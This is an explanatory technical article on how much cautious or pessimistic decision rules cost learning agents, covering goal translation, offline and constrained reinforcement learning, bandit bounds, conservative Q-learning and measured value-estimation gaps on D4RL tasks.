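# What pessimism costs learning agents: measured losses in offline reinforcement learning, constrained reinforcement learning and selective classification

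## What is pessimism in a learning agent, and how is its cost measured?

An artificial agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, and its builders usually state its goal in that model's terms. When a better model replaces the old one, it may describe the things the goal refers to differently or leave them out. A person or procedure then has to restate the goal in the new terms. This is called goal translation, and it can have more than one defensible result. An agent that has to act before anyone has chosen a translation can be cautious, for instance by judging each option by the plausible translation under which it does worst, but it will then pass over some good options.

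No experiment seems to have directly measured what a capable system loses by being cautious. Researchers have measured the losses from similar caution in offline reinforcement learning, constrained reinforcement learning and classification with an option to abstain. Much of this work concerns pessimism, which means deliberately rating uncertain options below their expected value.

### Goal translation

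An agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, and a quantum model may contain no atoms as distinct objects. If the agent switches to such a model, its old goal gives no value to any state it can now describe. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses this example and calls such an event an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model.

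De Blanc's remedy is to look for a map $\phi$ from the new model's states, $O_1$, to the old model's states, $O_0$. Let $U$ be the old goal, written as a utility function that gives every old state a number. The value of a new state $x$ is then $U(\phi(x))$, the utility of the old state that $x$ corresponds to. The map may also assign probabilities to several old states for a single new state, whose value is then the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

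He chooses $\phi$ so that each model can replace the other. When a state of the new model is translated into the old one, the old model's prediction of what an action does, translated back, should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. A computer search looks for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

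De Blanc tried this on a corridor. In the old model, the corridor has four squares in a row. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of being at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle square, which had no counterpart, between the old second square (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The split is harmless for this goal, because the right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

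The split matters if the old goal is one square further left, on the third of the four squares. The new fourth square then counts fully as the goal, but the middle square gets a value of about 0.5. That value comes from two sharp translations that fit the old model about equally well, one that counts the middle square as the goal and one that doesn't. Suppose something blocks the way to the fourth square, and staying at the left end is worth a certain 0.2 under either translation. An agent that averages the translations walks to the middle, since 0.5 is more than 0.2. An agent that looks at the worst case stays where it is, since the middle might be worth 0. Staying earns 0.8 less than walking to the middle if the middle square counts as the goal, and 0.2 more if it doesn't.

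The average is not necessarily the right answer, because the 0.5 comes from matching the predictions of two models, and a good match is not evidence about what the programmer wanted. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it requires too much computation for large models. His search, started from random values, ended in several different local optima. Someone who distrusts the probabilities has a reason to avoid an average that depends on them.

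Conservative goal translation means acting cautiously while several translations of a goal remain plausible. The agent can make a worst-case choice, scoring each option by the lowest utility that any plausible translation assigns to it and taking the option with the highest score, $\max_a \min_i U_i(a)$. It can keep to the status quo, which has the same result in the corridor because the agent already stands at the left end. Or it can defer by asking the programmer whether the middle square counts, which takes waiting time and the programmer's attention. De Blanc's own rule averages over the translations instead, so it serves as the neutral baseline for measuring losses from caution.

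### Three fields that have measured something similar

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recorded experience with no new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as one example: treatment histories show what physicians did and what followed, and no clinic would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. The records have gaps, and many different models of the world fit the records but differ about the gaps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the pessimistic response as choosing the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case over those models, $\max_\pi \min_m J(\pi, m)$, where $J(\pi, m)$ is the reward the policy would get if model $m$ were true. The neutral response replaces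 the minimum with an average. The corridor example has the same structure, with translations in place of models. However, an offline agent is unsure about facts, while the experimenter knows the reward and can run the finished policy in a simulator to measure how much reward it lost through caution. When the goal itself is in doubt, nobody has a known reward to measure against.

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent is cautious because it must keep a separately measured cost under a limit while maximising reward. For example, a delivery robot should be fast but may bump into people at most once in a thousand trips. The usual formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, adds the cost signal and the limit to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Nothing in this problem has to be uncertain, so the analogy with goal translation is looser than it is for offline learning.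 Constrained reinforcement learning is still relevant because one natural way to handle several plausible goals is to forbid whatever is terrible under any of them, and researchers in this field have measured how much an agent loses when some outcomes are forbidden.

Selective classification is the research area closest to deferral. A classifier, such as a program that sorts X-ray images into healthy and diseased, answers only when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If it answers 800 of 1,000 images and gets 16 of them wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 2 per cent. The other 200 images go to a fallback, which is whatever happens when the system does not act on its own judgement. Here, the fallback might be a radiologist. A stricter confidence threshold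 usually lowers both coverage and risk, and researchers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. How much is lost by abstaining depends heavily on how good and how expensive the fallback is. Each image is also a separate decision, so we can learn little from this field about how caution at one step changes the options at the next.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the measurements come from reinforcement learning, and they need some definitions, for which Levine and colleagues are a convenient source. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment. An action $a$ is what the agent does in it. The environment answers with a reward $r$, which is a number, and with a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

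$$\text{return} = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is typically a little below 1. At 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In practice the agent has only an estimate of it. A common way to obtain the estimate, Q-learning, builds each one from another, setting $Q(s,a)$ towards

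$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

or, in words, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state.

In the offline setting, the recorded data come from a behaviour policy, which might be a group of physicians, a hand-written controller or an earlier, half-trained agent. An out-of-distribution action is one with few or no examples in the data for the state in question. The maximum in the formula ranges over these actions too. As *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains, the neural network has to extrapolate a value for any action the behaviour policy never took. If it overestimates that value enough to win the maximum, the error also inflates the values of earlier states. An agent that could still experiment would try the overrated action, get a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate, but an offline agent has no way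 to do this.

Taking the highest of several value estimates inflates the result even when the errors average zero. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), consider $m$ actions that all have the same true value, where each estimate errs by a random amount between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

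Pessimism is the standard remedy. In the version that Che gives in *A Tutorial* (2025), the agent subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimate and chooses by what remains:

$$q_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \hat{q}(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the ordinary estimate, $U(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (This $U$ is unrelated to de Blanc's utility function.) When the agent can keep a separate entry for every state-action pair, the uncertainty is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. An action with 100 records therefore gets about a tenth of the penalty of an action with one.

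Other methods keep a range of estimates that fit the data and use the lowest. This is similar to subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Che points out that the minimum of two estimates equals their mean minus half the distance between them, so an agent that has estimates of 12 and 8 and uses the 8 has in effect subtracted a disagreement penalty of 2 from the mean of 10. Conservative Q-learning, a much-studied algorithm, instead lowers the estimates during training.

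If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent pursues actions whose values it overestimates, and if $\lambda$ is too large, it does little more than repeat the behavior in the data. Over-pessimism is any pessimism beyond the amount that gives the best true performance, and it accounts for most of the measured losses.

### Value error and lost return

"The cost of pessimism" can mean at least three different quantities. Studies report all of them, often without mentioning that one implies little about another.

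The error in the value estimate is the easiest measure to define. It is the difference between the Q-value the agent computes and the return its policy earns. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured it for DQN, a Q-learning agent with a neural network that played Atari video games. They recorded the agent's average estimate during training, then ran the learned policy and averaged the discounted returns it collected. The estimates were too high, sometimes far too high. For a pessimistic agent, the same procedure should give estimates that are lower than the returns.

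Underestimating an option's value does not always make an agent perform worse. Suppose an agent has two options, A with a true value of 10 and B with a true value of 8.

| What the penalty does | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Choice | Average value error | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 8 | A | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracts 5 from both | 5 | 3 | A | −5 | 0 |
| Subtracts 5 from A only | 5 | 8 | B | −2.5 | 2 |

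Subtracting 5 from both leaves A ahead, so the agent behaves exactly as before even though its estimates are badly wrong. Subtracting 5 from A alone makes the agent choose B and lose 2, even though the average error is half as large. The penalty changes the agent's choice only if it reverses the order of the options, which here means lowering A by over 2 points more than B. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about overestimates, noting that raising all values equally preserves the agent's preferences, while uneven errors can make its policy worse.

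Penalties are rarely even in practice. Uncertainty penalties, for example, are designed to grow where the data are thin. If a mediocre behaviour policy produced the data, the good actions may be the ones it seldom tried. *RankQ* (2026) makes a related criticism of conservative Q-learning, that it uniformly favours recorded actions over the policy's own.

Even a penalty that is the same at every step can change the agent's choice if the options differ in length. Suppose A earns its 10 over 50 steps and B earns its 8 over 5 steps, without discounting. Subtracting 0.05 per step lowers A to 7.5 and B to 7.75, so the agent now prefers B because it ends sooner.

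Pessimism can also help in the same example. Suppose the agent correctly estimates A at 10 but, for lack of data, estimates B at 13 instead of 8. Without a penalty, it takes B. A penalty of 5 lowers the estimate of B to 8, so the agent takes A and gets 2 more than it would have from B. A fair measure of the loss from pessimism must therefore allow negative values.

### Lost against what?

The measured loss in return depends on what the agent is compared with. One comparison is with a less pessimistic version of the same agent, which has a smaller $\lambda$ but the same data, network and training. This comparison best isolates the effect of pessimism.

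In an example from Ni and colleagues, an agent has 100 pulls on two slot machines. The first pays out half the time. The recorded data contain only pulls of the first machine, so the agent is about ten times as uncertain about the second. With a sufficiently heavy penalty on uncertainty, the agent only ever plays the first machine. With no penalty, it tries the second for a while and then settles on whichever pays better. The pessimistic agent comes out slightly ahead if the second machine is worse, because the unpenalised agent loses a little by trying it, but the unpenalised agent wins clearly if the second machine is better.

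So the same penalty on the same data slightly improves the agent's performance in one world and greatly reduces it in another, and the agent can't tell from the data which world it is in. Any single figure for the loss from pessimism therefore depends on an assumption about how good the untried options are.

This comparison can mislead when the unpenalised agent performs badly. The unpenalised agent of Ni and colleagues remembers what it has seen during the test, can change course, and plans over long horizons. Versions with short horizons fail through severe overestimation, and almost any amount of pessimism seems to lose little performance when compared with them. The informative comparison is with the same agent at its best setting of $\lambda$, which need not be zero.

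The remaining comparison is with an ideal agent. Theorists call the difference suboptimality, which Che writes as $v^*(x) - v^{\hat\pi}(x)$, the return of the best possible policy from a starting state $x$ minus the return of the learned one. If the second slot machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, an ideal player expects 90 wins in 100 pulls and the heavily penalised agent 50, a loss of 40. The loss is smaller when measured against the unpenalised agent, because that agent also uses some pulls to find out which machine is better. Suboptimality therefore includes losses caused by the limits of the data as well as by pessimism, since no offline agent, penalised or not, can count on finding a good action that nobody recorded.

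In constrained reinforcement learning, the natural comparison is with an agent that has no limit. This comparison has its own bias, because some of the unconstrained agent's reward may come from doing what the limit exists to prevent. Counting that reward as a loss from caution is correct when measuring how much reward the limit removes, but misleading when judging whether the caution was worthwhile.

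### The normalised score

Raw returns have arbitrary units, so most offline studies rescale them. The convention comes from D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets with matching simulators that Fu, Nachum and colleagues published in *D4RL* (2020). *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of the expert} - \text{return of a random policy}}$$

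The score rescales undiscounted return so that a random policy gets 0 and the reference expert gets 100. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the random policy has a return of −280.18 and the expert 12,135.0, so one point is worth about 124 units of return, and a policy with a return of 6,000 scores 50.6. On the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot either reaches its target or does not, a point is one more success in a hundred attempts. A ten-point loss on HalfCheetah is therefore hardly comparable to a ten-point loss on AntMaze. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100, so the distance to 100 is only a proxy for the distance to the ideal agent.

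Scores also depend on which dataset the agent learned from, and D4RL offers several for the same robot. Fu and colleagues made the "random" datasets with an untrained policy. For "medium", they stopped training a policy early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains all the experience collected while training a policy to that level, and "medium-expert" combines equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour. Scores for a given robot use the same scale across these datasets, so readers can see whether the same penalty lowers scores more on one kind of data than on another.

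## What does theory say pessimism must cost?

Theorists usually begin with a bandit, a problem in which an agent chooses among several actions, called arms, and has no changing state to track. In the offline version, the agent gets a record of earlier pulls and must choose one arm.

The pessimistic way to choose is the lower-confidence-bound rule. For each arm $i$, the agent averages the recorded rewards and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of pulls $n_i$ grows. It then takes the arm with the highest index:

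$$\text{index}_i = \hat\mu_i - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the record holds 400 pulls of arm A, averaging 0.50, and 4 pulls of arm B, averaging 0.90. With $c = 1$, the penalty is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B. A pessimistic agent subtracts the penalty from the average, a neutral agent ignores it, and an optimistic agent adds it.

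| Rule | Index of A | Index of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.45 | 0.40 | A |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| Optimistic | 0.55 | 1.40 | B |

If A's true mean is 0.50, the pessimistic choice of A earns 0.30 less than B would if B's true mean is 0.80, and 0.30 more if it is 0.20. Four pulls are too few to tell which is true.

The choice is close: if a fifth pull of B left its average unchanged, B's index would rise to 0.453 and the agent would switch. But $c = 1$ is a light penalty by the standards of the theory. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses $c = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ for $k$ arms when the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of about 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's true mean then lies within the penalty of its average. For two arms and 95 per cent confidence, $c$ is 2.72,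 and B would need 26 pulls at an average of 0.90 to overtake A.

### Why overestimates do more harm

The argument for accepting such a heavy penalty rests on an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate $\hat f(x)$ when the true value is $f(x)$ and the best option is $x^*$. They prove that the loss is at most

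$$\min_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)] + [f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big) + \max_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big)$$

The minimum is small if the estimate does not badly undervalue at least one good option, even if its values for all the others are far too low. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single bad option with an inflated estimate is enough to make it large.

They then apply this to agents that choose a policy from recorded data. Let $u(\pi)$ be a limit on the error in the estimated value of policy $\pi$ that holds with high probability, and let $\text{gap}(\pi)$ be how far $\pi$ falls short of the best policy. A setting $\alpha$ runs from 0, for an agent that takes the data at face value, to 1, for an agent that subtracts the whole uncertainty. The loss is then at most

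$$\min_\pi\Big(\text{gap}(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\max_\pi u(\pi)$$

At $\alpha = 0$, this is small only if we can accurately estimate the value of every policy from the data, including the bad ones. At $\alpha = 1$, the last term disappears and we need an accurate estimate for only one good policy, but the uncertainty about that policy now counts twice.

If the error limits in the two-arm example are the penalties of 0.05 and 0.50, and B's true mean is 0.80, the bound on the loss is 0.85 for the neutral agent and 0.40 for the fully pessimistic one. The neutral agent takes B and loses nothing, while the pessimistic agent loses 0.30. The pessimistic agent has the better guarantee but does worse, which is possible because the bounds only limit how large the loss can be.

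Buckman and colleagues add that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes. This may well be true of actual returns, but it does not follow from their formula. Raising $\alpha$ adds some of the uncertainty about one policy and removes the same fraction of the largest uncertainty about any policy, which is at least as large. The bound is therefore never lower than it is at full pessimism, so choosing $\alpha$ to minimise it would not protect against over-pessimism.

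A worst-case bound matters more if agents often come close to the worst case, and Buckman and colleagues argue that agents without pessimism do. In most realistic tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and there is far too little data to evaluate most policies. Some of these will look much better than they are, and the agent will choose one of those, which will probably be bad. This argument is plausible, but it relies on informal claims about what tasks are like and isn't part of the proof.

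The loss from pessimism also depends on what the penalty measures. Many algorithms penalise a policy for differing from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues call these proximal methods and show that they need not converge to the best policy even with unlimited data, because the penalty never goes away, whereas an uncertainty penalty fades as data accumulate. In their version, the agent only imitates the behaviour policy once the penalty weight $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99. At the time, they considered proximal penalties the only theoretically motivated option for neural networks, because nobody knew how to compute a better uncertainty estimate for them.

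The experiments mostly fit the theory. In four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, agents learned from 500,000 recorded steps collected by policies that ranged from near-optimal to random. The agent without pessimism did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal player. The pessimistic agent matched the near-optimal player and did somewhat better than the more random players. Freeway was an exception. The pessimistic agent barely did better there than plain imitation, while the agent without pessimism was close to optimal on data of intermediate randomness.

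### Why only the good policy needs data

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a more detailed account of the harm by splitting an agent's loss into parts, one of which they call spurious correlation. This part comes from the inflation that van Hasselt and colleagues described in the highest of several estimates, and it can be large when some arms have very few pulls.

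For example, suppose a good arm has a true mean of 1 and 100 recorded pulls, and ten bad arms each have a true mean of 0 and one recorded pull, with noise of standard deviation 1. A neutral agent picks a bad arm about 82 per cent of the time, because the highest of the ten single pulls usually exceeds 1. Pessimism greatly improves the agent's choices here, since a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ reduces that rate to about a quarter and a penalty of $2/\sqrt{n}$ reduces it to below 3 per cent.

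For a bandit, the proof that pessimism removes this problem takes one line. Write $b_i$ for the penalty on arm $i$ and assume that every average is within $b_i$ of the true mean $\mu_i$. If the agent chooses arm $j$ and the best arm is $*$, then

$$\mu_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_* - b_* \;\ge\; \mu_* - 2b_*$$

The chosen arm's true mean is at least its index, because the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error. Its index is at least the best arm's index, because the agent picks the arm with the highest index. The best arm's index is at most $2b_*$ below its true mean, because its average may be too low by up to $b_*$ and the agent subtracts another $b_*$. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best arm. This bound does not depend on how often the other arms were pulled.

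With the 95 per cent penalty above, the limit on the loss is 0.27 if the best arm has 400 pulls. If the best arm has only 4 pulls, the limit is 2.72, but the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway when true means lie between 0 and 1.

Jin and colleagues extend the result to problems with many steps. Their agent computes values backwards from the last step, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at each one. Its loss is at most twice the total penalty the best policy would incur along its own path. If rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features, and the data cover the best policy's path well enough, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it.

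They also prove that no offline algorithm can have a much smaller worst-case loss in these linear problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

Later work makes the bound more specific. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, derived what they call the intrinsic offline learning bound, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews it. Each state-action pair contributes an amount proportional to

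$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\sqrt{d^{\mu}(s,a)}}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{*}$ and $d^{\mu}$ are the probabilities that the best policy and the behaviour policy reach the pair, and the variance measures how random the outcome is. Suppose the best policy reaches some pair half the time. If the behaviour policy reaches it a quarter of the time, the ratio in front is 1, and if it does so once in a hundred times, the ratio is 5. An action with a fully predictable outcome adds nothing to this term, however rare it is in the data, as long as it occurs at all.

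When good actions are missing from the data, the guarantees become vacuous. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the states a target policy visits. A pessimistic method needs more samples as this coefficient grows. If it is infinite, no method can consistently improve the policy without further assumptions.

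### The case that pessimism is not special

Xiao and colleagues dispute that results like these single out pessimism as the right choice. They study rules that add $a/\sqrt{n_i}$ to each arm's average, where $a$ may be negative (pessimistic), zero (neutral) or positive (optimistic). They judge each rule by its largest loss on any problem, given how often each arm appears in the record. By this minimax standard, all the rules are optimal up to logarithmic factors, as long as the adjustment is not too large. Their worst-case losses shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm.

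The reason is that the least-tried arm may be the best, which a pessimistic agent would miss, or the worst, which an optimistic agent would choose, and there are too few data to tell which. This is compatible with the result of Jin and colleagues because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, that result weights each problem by how uncertain the best policy's outcome is. Under that weighting, a pessimistic agent is penalized little for missing a good arm that nobody tried.

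The rules differ on individual problems, depending on which arms the behaviour policy sampled. Suppose some arms are good, the rest are bad, and the record contains many pulls of some arms and almost none of the others. To choose well, the pessimistic agent needs many pulls of at least one good arm, while the optimistic agent needs many pulls of every bad arm. If the well-sampled arms include a good one and no bad ones, the pessimistic agent takes a good arm and the optimistic agent takes a rarely sampled bad one. If the well-sampled arms are exactly the bad ones, the pessimistic agent takes a bad arm and the optimistic agent takes a good one.

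Xiao and colleagues turn this into a probability. In their Proposition 1, the behaviour policy samples $m$ of $k$ arms without limit and pulls each of the others once, and every set of $m$ arms is equally likely. The upper bound on the loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

In this setting, the bound is essentially the shortfall of the best sampled arm for the pessimistic agent and of the worst unsampled arm for the optimistic agent. The pessimistic agent's bound is therefore smaller unless the $m$ sampled arms are the $m$ worst. That happens half the time when one of two arms is sampled, and for one of the 252 possible sets when five of ten are sampled.

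This supports pessimism when there are many options, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, it compares upper bounds, and the bound for optimism assumes that the agent picks the worst unsampled arm, when it may well pick a better one. Second, it assumes that the sampled arms are a random selection, and people rarely collect data that way. A hospital that has only used an outdated group of treatments has the kind of record that favours optimism, but such records are very rare under the proposition's assumption of random selection.

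The same researchers addressed the first weakness with simulations. With two arms, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which pessimism had the lowest actual loss quickly approached 1. But these problems still used randomly selected arms. When Xiao and colleagues built a 100-arm problem in which the behaviour policy seldom tried the best arm, or any of the ten best, and sampled the rest evenly, optimism did better.

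They also prove that for any rule, there is a problem on which some other rule, also near-optimal in the worst case, does better by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate. The proof uses two mirror-image problems. A rule that favours the first arm does extremely well on one problem and worse on the other, a rule that favours the second arm does the reverse, and no single rule can match both.

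The factor is a ratio of two losses, so it can be large even when both are tiny. With 100 pulls of each arm, the two arms in the proof are worth 1 and 0, and the even-handed rule still picks the wrong one less than once in a billion times. The theorem rules out a universally best rule but doesn't show that the wrong attitude leads to large losses.

Xiao and colleagues do offer a limited defence of pessimism. They measure a problem's difficulty by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value if you already knew which arm was best. The pessimistic rule's loss stays within a logarithmic factor of this difficulty on every problem, while the neutral and optimistic rules have no such limit. Pessimism is therefore the right choice for someone who wants to do well whenever the record contains good evidence about the best arm, and who accepts larger losses when it doesn't.

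### When the agent can try again

In all of these bandits, the agent makes one choice and cannot correct it. In Ni and colleagues' example with two slot machines, it can. Their unpenalised agent, which they call Bayesian, learned to test the unrecorded machine by training on an ensemble of reward models that disagreed widely about it. The heavily penalised agent stays with the recorded machine forever, because it never gathers the evidence that would lower its uncertainty about the unrecorded one.

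As a rough example, suppose the recorded machine pays out half the time, and an agent with 100 pulls tries the other one ten times before it commits. If the other machine pays out 20 per cent of the time, testing it loses 3 wins. If it pays out 80 per cent of the time, the agent gains about 30 wins over one that never tests it, assuming ten pulls are enough to identify the better machine. An agent too cautious to test therefore saves 3 wins or loses about 30, whereas in the one-shot choice between A and B caution could save or lose the same amount. This difference depends on tests losing little and being reversible, and it would vanish if one bad pull could end the game.

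Ni and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on how wrong a model $m$ of the world can be while still fitting the recorded data. For a policy $\pi$, they divide the model's average squared error in the situations that $\pi$ would reach if the model were true by its average squared error on the recorded data. A high ratio means that the policy leads to situations where the model's error is large but hard to detect from the data. The robust data-coverage ratio is the highest such ratio among all models that fit the data. The Bayesian data-coverage ratio averages the two errors over all the models, weighted by their probability, before dividing.

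They prove that the Bayesian ratio is never higher than the robust one, and it can be finite when the robust one is infinite. Suppose one model has an error of 0.02 where the policy goes and 0.01 on the data, a ratio of 2. Another model fits the data perfectly but has an error of 0.50 where the policy goes, so its ratio is infinite. The robust ratio takes the worst case, so it is infinite too. The Bayesian ratio averages each error over the models before dividing, so if the second model has a probability of 10 per cent, it is $0.068/0.009$, or about 7.6.

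Their main theorem is that, for some datasets and sets of models, the Bayesian agent outperforms the worst-case agent by a margin that grows with the gap between the ratios and shrinks as the dataset grows. This holds with some positive probability in a case they constructed, so it shows that pessimism can reduce performance this much, not that it usually does. The Bayesian agent also has to give the true model some probability, and the data must adequately cover its own policy as well as the ideal one, a requirement they call the "price of Bayesianism". On their benchmark tasks, the effect of a penalty varied by dataset.

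### From worst cases to typical losses

These bounds are often too loose to use as estimates. In the setting Xiao and colleagues study, true means lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1. For two arms, the upper bound they prove for their whole family of rules drops below 1 only when both arms have more than about 200 pulls.

Tighter constants would not be enough to predict a typical loss, because that also depends on which problems are common. In the earlier example of arms A and B, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and B's true mean can only be 0.80 or 0.20, an average of 0.90 over four pulls is about 2.6 times as likely when the true mean is 0.80. If both values were equally common among rarely tried arms, B would have a 72 per cent chance of being the better arm, and the pessimistic choice of A would lose 0.13 on average. If only one rarely tried arm in ten were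 good, choosing A after the same four pulls would gain about 0.17 on average.

The break-even point is about 28 per cent good arms. The bounds of Buckman, Jin, Xiao and their colleagues hold for any percentage of good arms, so nobody can use them to derive the actual percentage, which depends on the environment and on how the people or programs that produced the data chose what to try.

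## How far do conservative agents underestimate their own prospects?

An offline agent that overrates an unfamiliar action cannot correct the error by trying it. Even small errors can grow very large, because the agent calculates each estimate from its estimate for the next step. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the network overrates the best-looking next action by 1 point at every step, the errors add up to a 99-point overestimate of the agent's return. If the network instead overrates that action by 2 per cent of its value, each round of updates multiplies the old estimate by 0.99 × 1.02, which is slightly more than 1, and the estimates grow without limit.

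Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm, CQL for short, that errs in the other direction.

### How CQL lowers its estimates

Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target, written $y$ below. CQL adds a penalty, and training minimises the sum:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

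Here $D$ is the recorded data, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that favours those with high estimates, whether or not they appear in the data. Training lowers the first average, which pushes down the estimates for the actions $\mu$ favours. The second average has a minus sign, so training raises it, which pushes up the estimates for recorded actions. The squared error pulls the estimates back towards their targets, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to that pull. The main practical version replaces the first average with a smooth approximation of the maximum, so training pushes the highest estimates down hardest.

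If the agent keeps a separate entry for every state-action pair, the result of one update has an exact form:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent of the time, while the learned policy takes each half the time. Let $\mu$ equal the learned policy and $\alpha$ equal 1. The update then puts A 0.44 above its target and B 4 below, so the gap between the familiar and the unfamiliar action widens by 4.44. Averaged over the learned policy's choices, the estimate falls by 1.78. Averaged over the behaviour policy's choices, the changes cancel out.

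The penalty's terms always cancel when averaged over the recorded behaviour, so the penalty leaves that behaviour's average value unchanged. It lowers the average value of any policy that departs from the recorded behaviour, which widens the gap between them. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL makes the behaviour policy look better, relative to $\mu$, than it is.

The targets for earlier states also include these lowered estimates. If every state were like the one in the example and the discount factor were 0.99, the shortfall of 1.78 per step would add up to 178.

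Under the lower-bound theorem, if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the data, then with high probability the value estimate in every recorded state, averaged over the learned policy's actions, is no higher than the policy's true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it is for A. The theorem holds when Q-values are stored as separate table entries. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear models and some neural networks, but leave the deep networks that CQL uses in practice to future work. For the bound to hold in the full algorithm, the policy must also change slowly, so they gave it a lower learning rate than the Q-values.

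The theorem does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value. The penalty also depends on how often the behaviour policy chose an action relative to the others, not on the number of examples. Even if B had 100,000 records, an $\alpha$ of 1 would still put its estimate 4 below its target. The $\alpha$ that the theorem requires shrinks as the data grow, but someone has to lower the value in use. With a fixed $\alpha$, CQL has the weakness that Buckman and colleagues found in proximal methods, whose penalty never goes away.

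### The measured gap

Kumar and colleagues checked agents' value estimates on three D4RL datasets for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For each agent, they averaged the predicted value of its own policy over the recorded states and subtracted the discounted return that the policy earned. Negative numbers in the table are underestimates.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the upward push | BEAR | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
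|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | +65.9 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |
| hopper-mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| hopper-medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | +4.3 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions but adds no penalty to the values. The last two columns are for agents that train several networks and use the lowest estimate.

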